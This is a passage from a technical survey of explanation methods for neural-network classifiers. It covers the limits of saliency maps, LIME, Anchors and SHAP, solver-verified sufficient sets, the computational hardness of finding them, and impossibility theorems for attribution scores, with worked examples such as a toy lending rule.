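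Every method did worse on the complex tasks. Only a version of LRP succeeded for every combination in any of them, and it did so only on the task that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in the sample images, whatever rule the network had learned, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from the maps. The same pattern appeared with two larger network architectures. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of the threshold in its worst case, even on the simple tasks.

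Some of the failures on the complex tasks may be the fault of the answer key. Take the task in which, if the small box is present, the class is 1 when the large box is present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the class is 1 for B and 0 for A. This is the switch from the discussion of Shapley values, with the small box as the switch. We can treat the letter and the presence of each box as three discrete inputs and work out the minimal sufficient sets:

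| Objects in the image | Class | Objects to highlight | Object to ignore | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and both boxes | 1 | both boxes | B | {small box, large box}, {B, large box} |
| B and the large box | 1 | B | large box | {B, no small box}, {B, large box} |
| A and the small box | 0 | small box | A | {small box, no large box}, {A, no large box} |

In each row, the object that the key says to ignore belongs to a minimal sufficient set. For example, if an image contains B and both boxes, removing the small box would make the class depend on the letter, and the class would still be 1. B is therefore a relevant input, but Kim and colleagues count highlighting it against the method. This problem affects three of the six kinds of image in this task that contain an object to ignore, and the other conditional tasks have the same form.

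The answer key is sound for the simple tasks, and for images with both boxes in the task that requires them, because each of these decisions has only one minimal sufficient set. The poor results for gradients on the simple tasks are therefore solid evidence about the networks in this study. The drop in performance on the conditional tasks is harder to interpret. The key also cannot highlight anything when a decision depends on a missing object, such as when the class is 0 because there is no large box.

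### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed tests that don't require knowing which inputs are the right ones. An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't reveal much about the trained network. Kim and colleagues report that only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. According to Schwenke and Atzmueller, the results show that several methods behave somewhat like edge detectors, which outline the shapes in an image whatever the network does.

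A method can pass these tests by depending on the weights and still highlight the wrong inputs, as both methods that passed have since done. The plain gradient failed for every combination of objects in Kim and colleagues' simple tasks, and Grad-CAM ranked a needed input below an idle one in almost half of the logic-gate examples.

A failure on this test is also hard to interpret. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 1), gradient times input gives both inputs coded as 0 a score of 0, so the explanations for a trained lender and a random one must agree on two of the three inputs. Similarly, if an image shows a white digit on a black background coded as zero, the map can only highlight the digit, whether or not the network is trained. The maps are similar partly because the method multiplies by the input and partly because of the choice of images, and they would be less similar for images with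 few black pixels.

Two papers from 2021, one by Kokhlikyan and colleagues and one by Yona and Greenfeld, re-examined the randomisation tests. Schwenke and Atzmueller cite them to support the point that a method may perform differently on a different task. The tests remain useful for catching methods that ignore the network altogether, but they can't show that a method finds the inputs a decision depends on.

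### Checking explanations with a solver

A solver can check an explanation of a classifier trained on real data, without a planted answer. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translated each classifier into logical constraints and checked whether any allowed input matched the explanation but got a different decision.

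In one example, an animal classifier labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explains this with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But a toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, and the classifier labels it an amphibian. The rule is therefore not sufficient for the decision, although it correctly describes many reptiles.

The solver can also repair such a rule by running the deletion algorithm and trying to free the inputs outside the rule first. For the pit viper, this gives a sufficient set with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. Two of the six come from the original rule, which had four conditions.

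Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations for every distinct case in five datasets about income, loans, reoffending and credit. Anchors determines the length of its own rules. LIME ranks the inputs, so they gave it the size of a minimal sufficient set and used that many inputs from the top of the ranking.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME explanations that are not sufficient | Anchors that are not sufficient | Average conditions in an anchor | Average after correction |
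|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 9 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 15 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 11 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 21 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last column gives the average rule size after the solver repaired insufficient rules and removed unnecessary conditions from sufficient ones. These sizes explain why the failure rates vary so much. For the loans, one or two conditions were usually enough to determine the decision, and Anchors nearly always found them. German credit needed nine conditions on average, so rules with about two were unlikely to be sufficient.

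Some explanations were sufficient but longer than necessary. This was true of at most 1.7% of Anchors explanations on any dataset, but of 14.6% of LIME explanations on German credit and 20.6% on COMPAS, the dataset named after a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. On German credit, only one explanation in a thousand from either method was both sufficient and minimal.

The comparison with LIME isn't quite fair to Anchors. On German credit, LIME could use about nine inputs per explanation, because it was given the size of a minimal sufficient set found by the solver. Longer explanations are more likely to be sufficient, which may be why LIME seems better on every dataset except the loan dataset.

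These percentages also don't measure how often the explanations would mislead someone in practice. An anchor can meet its usual standard of 95% precision and still fail this check because of a single exception, which may be a combination of values that no real person could have. Knowing what share of matching inputs got a different decision would have separated slightly imperfect rules from badly wrong ones. The results do show that users can't take a short rule from Anchors, or the top few inputs from LIME, as a guarantee.

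### When a ranking does find a sufficient set

Heuristic scores can still identify some of the right inputs, as SHAP did in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits. For one family of classifiers, a simple ranking is guaranteed to find a smallest sufficient set.

These are linear classifiers, where each input adds an amount to a total and the decision is positive if the total is above zero. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, define δᵢ as the most that the total can fall when input i changes. If the current total is Γ, a set S is sufficient exactly when

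Γ − Σ δᵢ > 0

where the sum runs over the inputs outside S. To find a smallest sufficient set, start with nothing fixed and keep fixing the input with the largest remaining δ until the condition holds. No other set of the same size prevents a larger fall, so no smaller set can be sufficient.

The example is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent within each class. It guesses whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, the evidence totals 2.56 in favour of "young", so the classifier guesses "young". The values of δ for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Station 3 has a δ of 0 because liking it already counts against "young". With stations 1 and 2 fixed, the total can fall by at most 2.49, to 0.07, so the guess stays "young"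 whether or not the listener likes stations 3 and 4.

Shapley values give the same order if each station is equally likely to be liked or disliked, independently of the others, and we explain the total rather than the decision. The Shapley value of an input is then the amount it adds minus the average of its two possible amounts. This equals δ/2 for stations 1, 2 and 4, and is negative for station 3. Someone who ranked the stations by signed Shapley value would therefore put stations 1 and 2 at the top, but couldn't tell from the values alone that two stations were enough.

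Ranking by δ also never places an irrelevant input strictly above a relevant one. Suppose input j belongs to a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain i, and δᵢ is at least as large as δⱼ. Replacing j with i gives another sufficient set. Removing i from this new set leaves the old set without j, which is not sufficient. So i must also belong to some minimal sufficient set.

The lender's decision can be written in this form, because an applicant gets the loan exactly when x1 + x2 − 2x3 is at least 0. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), the values of δ are 1, 1 and 2, so x3 ranks first, and {x3} is the smallest sufficient set. You can't tell from the ranking that x1 and x2 together would also have been enough. For XOR and the switch, no linear total gives the right decisions, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

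## What does it cost to find the support, and what are its own limits?

For a linear classifier, adding up a few numbers shows whether a set of inputs is sufficient, and sorting the inputs finds a smallest sufficient set. Nobody knows a method that works as quickly for every neural network, and there are strong reasons to think none exists.

### Checking one set

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The standard example of a problem in NP is SAT, which asks whether any values of the variables make a given logical formula true. Values that make the formula true are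 the proof of a "yes". Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no efficient algorithm solves SAT.

Deciding whether a set of inputs is sufficient is in coNP, as Wäldchen and colleagues note, because one counterexample proves that the set is not sufficient. It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. For any formula ψ, we can build a classifier that outputs 1 if ψ is false or if an extra bit t is 1. For an input with t = 1, the decision is 1, and the empty set is sufficient exactly when no values make ψ true. A fast general test for sufficiency would therefore solve SAT quickly. The problem is equally hard for neural networks, since a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, as the lender's network does.

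The deletion algorithm runs one such test per input, so finding a minimal sufficient set among n inputs requires n hard tests. Solvers often complete them quickly, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Searching for a small set

Allowing exceptions makes each test harder. A δ-relevant set may have some counterexamples, so finding one no longer shows that a set fails. The test has to compare the number of counterexamples with a threshold, and 60 free bits already have about 10¹⁸ combinations. PP is the class of counting questions of this kind, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true.

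Finding a small δ-relevant set also requires searching through the possible sets. This puts the problem in the class NP^PP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof, but checking the proof may require answers to PP questions. Here the proof is the set itself, and the PP question is whether it is δ-relevant. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

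Wäldchen and colleagues prove hardness by starting from E-MAJ-SAT, a problem already known to be NP^PP-complete. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the other variables make it true. In E-MAJ-SAT the solver chooses values, whereas in the explanation problem the values are given and the solver chooses which ones to hold fixed. To express the first kind of choice through the second, they give each of the k variables a twin. In the input to be explained, the original is 0 and the twin is 1, so fixing the original stands for choosing 0 and fixing the twin stands for choosing 1.

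The new formula also contains a random bit that flips the output half of the time whenever some variable differs from its twin. Those cases come out true exactly half of the time, so they can't affect whether the overall share of true outputs is above or below one half. In the remaining cases every variable equals its twin, so holding a twin at 1 forces its original to be 1. Further clauses ensure that fixing other variables doesn't help the search, and additional random bits move the threshold from one half to δ.

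Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting. If the user only needs to distinguish sets with a probability of at least δ from sets with a probability below δ − γ, and accepts either answer in between, 2 ln 3/γ² random samples give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the test makes errors as rare as the user likes. For γ = 0.05, the test needs 879 samples, regardless of how many inputs the classifier has.

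The search remains hard even with this concession. Returning all d inputs overestimates the size of the smallest set by a factor of at most d. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any α between 0 and 1 and any δ below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500, so the result rules out even very loose guarantees in general.

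The proof turns a formula ψ into a classifier with two kinds of inputs, all equal to 1 in the case to be explained. The first kind consists of several copies of each variable in ψ, and the classifier treats a variable as 1 only if all its copies are 1. The second kind is a very long list of bits. The classifier outputs 1 if ψ is true or if every bit in the list is 1.

If some assignment makes ψ true, the copies of the variables it sets to 1 form a small δ-relevant set. Each of the other variables will almost certainly count as 0, because at least one of its random copies is likely to be 0. If no assignment makes ψ true, the output is 1 only when the whole list is 1, so a δ-relevant set must contain nearly all of the list. For a formula with 100 variables and δ = 0.95, 11 copies of each variable are enough, so the smallest set has at most 1,100 inputs in the first case, while the list in the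 second case could have a million bits. An algorithm that estimated the size of the smallest set even roughly would tell the two cases apart, and so would solve SAT.

These theorems concern the worst case, and nobody trains classifiers like the ones in the proofs. Wäldchen and colleagues stress this and note that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice. The theorems still rule out a fast method that always works and gives a useful guarantee about the set's size. Sampling can approximate Shapley values, but no comparable shortcut exists for finding the smallest δ-relevant set.

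### Classifiers that are easier to explain

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lists several types of classifier for which researchers can find sufficient sets with guarantees, including decision trees, linear models and monotonic classifiers. Checking whether a set is sufficient is simple for these three.

A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. A set is sufficient if every path to a leaf with a different decision contradicts one of the fixed values. The lender's rule can be written as a tree that tests debt first, then income, then collateral. Its two paths to a refusal are "debt, no income" and "debt, income, no collateral". Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 contradicts both, so {x1, x2} is sufficient for the applicant (1, 1, 0). A tree has no more paths than nodes, so the check is fast. Counting is also easy,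 because the share of combinations that end at each leaf depends only on how many free inputs its path tests.

In a monotonic classifier, raising an input can never lower the class. Checking a set therefore takes only two runs of the classifier, one with all the free inputs at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the original decision, so does every combination of values in between. Naive Bayes classifiers add up evidence linearly, which is why the radio-station example needed only a sum.

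Fast checks make a minimal set easy to find, but not necessarily a smallest one. For a tree, a smallest set is a smallest hitting set of the contradictions on the paths to a different decision, and hitting-set problems have no known fast solution in general. Combining many trees also removes the fast check, because a different decision no longer corresponds to a single path. *FAME* lists random forests and neural networks among the models for which finding even a minimal set is computationally hard.

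### How far solvers reach with neural networks

Recent work on neural networks tries to make each solver query faster, or to use fewer queries. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and track the error this could introduce. The smaller network outputs a range of scores for each class. If the original class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the set is sufficient for the full network too. If not, the solver produces a counterexample, and the algorithm tries it on the full network. If it also changes the full network's decision, the input being tested has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the smaller network was too crude, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time.

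The tests used handwritten digits, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs. Compared with running the solver on the full network, the method cut the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for photographs and 56% for signs, though the signs still took nearly three hours each.

Sensitivity scores are useful for choosing the order in which the algorithm tries the inputs. On the digits, trying the least sensitive pixels first gave sets of 153 pixels on average, compared with 176 when Bassan and colleagues ordered the pixels by Shapley values and 231 when they went through the image in sequence. A poor ranking can make the set larger or the search slower, but the set will still be sufficient because the solver checks every step.

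*FAME* instead frees many pixels at once. Pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. For the lender's applicant (1, 1, 0), any one input can be freed, but freeing all three allows a refusal. The method therefore calculates a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score could exceed the original class's. Each pixel adds a worst-case amount to this bound, and the method can safely free any group whose amounts together fit within the available margin. It then tightens the bounds by limiting how many of the remaining pixels may change, and frees another group.

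The largest test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers and two residual blocks (the "2B"). Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. A single pass of *FAME* freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated passes freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor. The remaining pixels form sufficient sets, but nobody has shown that these sets are minimal. The paper also reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which adds a final step to free individual pixels. That step should never lower the number, so the two averages may come from different images.

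On four smaller networks, the paper's explanations contain fewer inputs than those of the previous best method, VeriX+, in three cases and more in the fourth (333 instead of 313). The paper's claim that its explanations are consistently smaller is therefore slightly too strong. One of the four networks has just two hidden layers of ten units each.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse a solver's work from one question to the next. A solver often assumes that certain ReLUs are on and others off, and finds that some combinations are impossible. If the next question allows only a subset of the inputs that the previous one allowed, those combinations are still impossible, and the solver can skip them. In a search for a sufficient set, this happens after a failed attempt to free a group of pixels, because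 the next question fixes some of them again. After a successful attempt, the next question frees different pixels, so the solver can't reuse the combinations it ruled out.

The gain for explanations was tiny. The solver had anything to reuse for only 70 of 1,000 traffic signs, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 inputs to 844.2 within the same time limit. The 1.9-times speed-up that Elsaleh and colleagues report comes from a different task, checking a controller for docking spacecraft.

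Queiroz and colleagues' method of dividing the input intervals addresses the same bottleneck. Within a small part of the input space, more ReLUs are certain to be on or certain to be off, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. A set must then pass the test in every part.

| Work | Data and network | How far freed pixels may move | Average time | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
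| Bassan and colleagues | digits, 7 hidden layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 2 minutes | 204 of 784 |
| Bassan and colleagues | photographs, 2 convolutional and 2 other hidden layers | 0.001 | 20 minutes | 308 of 1,024 |
| Bassan and colleagues | traffic signs, 2 convolutional layers and 1 other hidden layer | 0.01 | 2.8 hours | 231 of 1,024 |
| *FAME*, repeated passes | photographs, ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 32 minutes | 548 of 1,024 |
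| Elsaleh and colleagues | traffic signs, convolutional network | anywhere | stopped at a time limit | 844 |

The first three sizes come from runs that stopped slightly before the average finishing time, so some of those sets are not minimal. All of these networks are much smaller than current language models, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

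### Guarantees for a small neighbourhood

The range allowed for the free inputs, shown in the third column of the table, matters as much as the run times. Of the researchers in the table, only Elsaleh and colleagues let the free inputs take any allowed value, as sufficiency requires. The others let each free pixel vary only within a short distance of its original value, called the radius, so the set guarantees the decision only for images that look almost identical to the original.

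A small radius can make the support empty. Suppose each of the lender's inputs may move by at most 1/3 from the applicant (1, 1, 0) while staying between 0 and 1. Then x3 is at most 1/3 and x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 1/3, so the network's output is always 1. The empty set is therefore sufficient within this neighbourhood, even though the decision depends on all three inputs over the full range. No other applicant is within this distance, so the guarantee covers only this applicant, whose decision the lender already knows.

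Something similar happens with the photographs. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.001 therefore contains no other image that such a file could store. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because the network was not very robust. The guarantee still covers real-valued inputs that a program could feed directly to the network, but it covers no other photograph stored this way. A radius of 0.01 or 2/255 allows a change of two levels in each direction.

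The size of a set therefore means little without the radius. On the digits, raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average set size from 59 pixels to 219. A small set may mean that the decision depends on a few pixels, or only that the other pixels were allowed to change very little.

Local guarantees are useful for studying robustness. If a set of pixels is sufficient within a radius, an attacker whose changes stay within that radius has to alter at least one pixel in the set to change the decision. Sampling is a poor substitute for these guarantees, even within the radius. When Bassan and colleagues checked sets that Anchors had found by sampling, only 25% were sufficient for the digits, 17% for the traffic signs and 3% for the photographs.

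They also applied their method to a small medical text classifier, where each explanation took less than a second. The guarantee there covers small changes to a sentence's embedding, which they say preserve the meaning. Because the network's inputs are the entries of the embedding, you can't tell from a set of about seven entries which words mattered, or infer from the guarantee what would happen if one word were replaced with another.

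### Too many sets, and sets that are too large

Even with faster solvers, there can be too many minimal sufficient sets to list. A unanimous vote of 101 people has about 2 × 10²⁹. Those sets all have the same structure, so one sentence can describe them, but the sets for a neural network have no such description. A program that returns only one set chooses it arbitrarily, and a lender accused of discrimination could deliberately choose one that leaves out citizenship.

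One alternative to listing the minimal sufficient sets is to ask about particular inputs. To find out whether every set includes citizenship, it is enough to change citizenship alone and see whether the decision changes. Finding out whether at least one set includes it can take a long search, and that question matters more for a discrimination complaint.

A list of 548 pixels is also too long to reason with, though a reader can view the pixels as a picture. Bassan and colleagues found that 93% of the pixels in their sets for traffic signs lay within the area that people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This makes the pictures easier to interpret, but the percentage measures agreement with human expectations, not how much a set explains. A correct explanation would score badly if the network had learned to use the background.

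A large set may also accurately describe a complicated classifier, as it does for XOR. The available ways to shorten a set, such as tolerating exceptions or reducing the radius, all weaken the guarantee.

A sufficient set doesn't rank its members either. Removing any member of a minimal set destroys the guarantee, but some removals lower the probability of the decision more than others. For example, {x1, x3} is sufficient for the refused applicant (0, 0, 1). If the free inputs are random bits, fixing only the debt (x3) leads to a refusal with probability 3/4, while fixing only the lack of income (x1) does so with probability 1/2, so the debt contributes more. Unlike the guarantee, these probabilities depend on an assumption about which applicants are likely.

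### Inputs that never occur

Certain sufficiency requires the decision to hold for every combination of allowed values of the other inputs, including combinations that describe a person who could not exist or an image that looks like static. A set may therefore have to include extra inputs just to rule out these cases.

*Eliminating The Impossible* (2022) deals with this by adding background knowledge. It extracts rules from the dataset, such as "anyone with this job has at least this much education", and gives them to the solver as constraints, so the solver ignores counterexamples that break a rule. The definitions don't change, and the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets still holds, because both depend only on which inputs are allowed.

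Suppose income and collateral always occur together, as in the population used earlier for Shapley values. This leaves four possible applicants, and the lender refuses only (0, 0, 1).

| Applicant (1, 1, 0) | Minimal sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| No background knowledge | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| Income and collateral always occur together | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |

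The rule shortens {x1, x2} to either of its members, because fixing one now fixes the other. It also lengthens the contrastive sets. Without the rule, {x1, x3} described a refusal at (0, 1, 1), which represents an applicant with collateral but no income. No such applicant exists in this population.

Correct rules only remove inputs from consideration, which can't create a counterexample, so every set that was sufficient before is still sufficient and may now contain a smaller sufficient set. Any set that can change the decision under the rules could also change it without them, so contrastive sets stay the same or grow. The paper therefore presents background knowledge as a way to get shorter answers to "why?" and more realistic answers to "why not?".

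The same reasoning applies when a solver checks explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Excluding impossible inputs can only raise the share of explanations that pass or leave it unchanged, so some failures in earlier checks may have come from such inputs. Other failures certainly came from possible inputs. For example, the toad that was a counterexample to the pit viper rule was in the dataset, so no correct background rule would exclude it.

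Background knowledge can also lead an explanation to omit an input that the classifier uses. Suppose again that x2 records citizenship, and that in the lender's data everyone with an income is a citizen and everyone without one is not. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set without this rule is {x1, x2}, which shows that the approval depends on citizenship. With the rule, {x1} is enough, and an explanation could mention only income. The classifier would still refuse a non-citizen with an income and a debt if one applied. *Eliminating The Impossible* offers a partial remedy by reporting which rules an explanation relied on. The applicant would then see that income was enough only on the assumption that everyone with an income is a citizen, and could challenge that assumption.

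## Which questions can no list of input scores answer?

Sufficient sets are slow to compute and can be very long, so many users will still prefer a list with one score per input. A better scoring method could avoid some faults of these lists, but others come from the format itself, because a list of n numbers can hold only a limited amount of information about a network.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) makes this point very generally. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness in most applications, but it doesn't determine how faithful an interpretable explanation can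 be. Other theorems identify more precisely what lists of scores leave out.

### Slopes and totals

A linear model of n inputs, w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, has n + 1 parameters. The n weights show how the score responds to each input, but calculating the score also requires b. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, each with its own weights and constant.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) builds on this observation to prove that attributions cannot, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence means that the attributions depend only on the weights and constant of the linear piece that contains the input, not on where in the piece the input lies. Plain gradients satisfy this condition. Completeness, as the paper defines it, means that a user can calculate the score, or its difference from a baseline's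 score, from the attributions and the inputs. For example, attributions that sum to that difference are complete.

No method can satisfy both conditions for all piecewise-linear functions, because n numbers that stay fixed throughout a piece would have to encode n + 1 parameters. (This counting argument assumes that the attributions vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does.)

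Integrated gradients are complete, so they must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points, raising x1 increases the score three times as fast as raising x2. Yet x2 ranks higher in the top row and ties with x1 in the middle row, because the path from the baseline begins in a region where x2 has the larger weight. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Each row correctly divides the score's rise along the path between the two inputs, but someone who used it to decide which input to change could choose the wrong one.

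Srinivas and Fleuret give scores to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. In a ReLU network, multiplying each input and each bias by its derivative and adding the results gives exactly the network's score. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 1), the debt contributes −1 and the constant 1 in the lender's formula contributes +1, which add up to 0. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 0), the constant gets the whole score, as in one version of LRP. This attribution is exact, but it would not help the applicant understand the approval. In convolutional networks, the biases' scores have positions in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret can combine them with the input scores into one map, but the map is only an approximate summary.

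### How the score behaves near an input

People often want to know what would happen if an input changed a little, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score or have no effect on it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether people can answer such questions from attributions. They cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

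Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises as an input increases near a given case, and the alternative that it falls. The user chooses between the hypotheses by applying a rule to the attributions for that case, with no other information. The true negative rate is the probability that the rule accepts the null hypothesis when it holds, and the true positive rate is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative holds. Each rate is the lowest such probability over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both rates, and any other way of guessing without the attributions also gives rates that sum to 1.

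The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions under mild assumptions about the network, and so do the usual SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any such method and any pair of local behaviours, the two rates sum to at most 1, so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

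Three small ReLU networks with a single input show how this happens. Take the input x = 2 and the baseline 0.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Attribution of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | score rises |
| 1 − r(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| r(x) − 2r(x − 3/2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | score falls |

By completeness, the attribution equals the difference between the scores at 2 and 0, however the function behaves near 2. The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near x and any attribution, then changes the function outside that neighbourhood until the average score over the baseline gives the chosen attribution. Two models with opposite behaviour near x can therefore have identical attributions, and any rule that uses only the attributions must give the same answer for both.

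The proof assumes that the model class contains these bent functions, as reasonably large ReLU networks do, that inputs vary continuously, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The proof does not cover bits. If a classifier has one input bit and the baseline is that bit's other value, the attribution is exactly the effect of flipping it. With several bits, attributions can still be ambiguous, as in the earlier example where AND and majority had identical Shapley values but different sensitive inputs.

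The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. If the neighbourhood is small enough for the model, the gradient correctly shows whether the score responds to an input, while complete and linear methods still can't guarantee doing better than guessing. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes.

### Does this happen with trained networks?

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that for x = 1 and certain baselines, the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. But their calculation assumes that the baseline values average zero, which the stated result does not require. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which meets the stated conditions,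 the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, including credit applications and chemical measurements of wine, and three collections of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the scores. They then checked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

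- **Direction:** is the average score higher when the input goes up than when it goes down?
- **Response:** does the score vary more than it does for 80% of comparable changes?

They tried 40 cutoffs for each method to avoid depending on one. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average case in the rescaled tables, than with a baseline that set every input to its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but not on the images.

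Every method failed on the images, so completeness can't be the whole explanation there. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which would make local slopes better predictors of larger changes. The image results cover only ten sampled pixels per test, and the SHAP scores came from an approximation that masks groups of pixels. Still, neither the theory nor these experiments give much support for reading a positive SHAP value as advice to increase an input.

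### Asking the model directly

Once the question is precise, a user can run the model on changed inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for testing whether a score responds to an input at all. The user tries random values of that input within the range of interest and reports a response if any of them changes the score. This test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a real response, with a probability that depends on how abruptly the score can change.

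Suppose the score never changes faster than the input, the input may move by 0.05, and we want to detect any response that reaches 0.01. If the score differs from its original value by 0.01 at some point, it must also differ everywhere within 0.01 of that point. That interval is 0.02 long, or 40% of the range, so five random queries detect the response with 92% probability.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, the chance that one random query detects the response falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries would give a detection rate above 90%. That estimate is too low for the worst case, because the largest response may be at the edge of the range, where only half the interval fits. The probabilities are then 0.2 for one input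 and 0.2¹⁰ for ten, so a 90% detection rate takes 11 queries for one input and about 22 million for ten.

When inputs are discrete, changing them one at a time shows whether any single change alters the decision, without any assumption about how fast the score varies. Testing combinations can take many more queries, up to 2ᵏ − 1 to cover every change to k bits.

*The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking inputs and observing the model's output as a communication channel. If an explanation requires more information than the channel can carry, no method can recover it reliably. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 1,000. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, so identifying the right ten from decisions alone can take at least 78 queries, even without noise. Narrow questions need far less information, so it helps a lot to state the task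 first.

### Changing the coding of the inputs

Direct queries also give the same answer however a programmer codes the inputs, but some attributions change with the coding. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it. If a unit computes w·x + b and every input x becomes x + m, changing the bias to b − w·m keeps the unit's output the same. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights and make the same predictions for corresponding inputs.

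The lender could do this by coding "no" as −1 and "yes" as 0, instead of 0 and 1. The refused applicant with no income, no collateral and an unpaid debt would then be coded as (−1, −1, 0) rather than (0, 0, 1).

| Method | "No" = 0, "yes" = 1 | "No" = −1, "yes" = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0, 0, −1) | (−1/2, −1/2, 0) |

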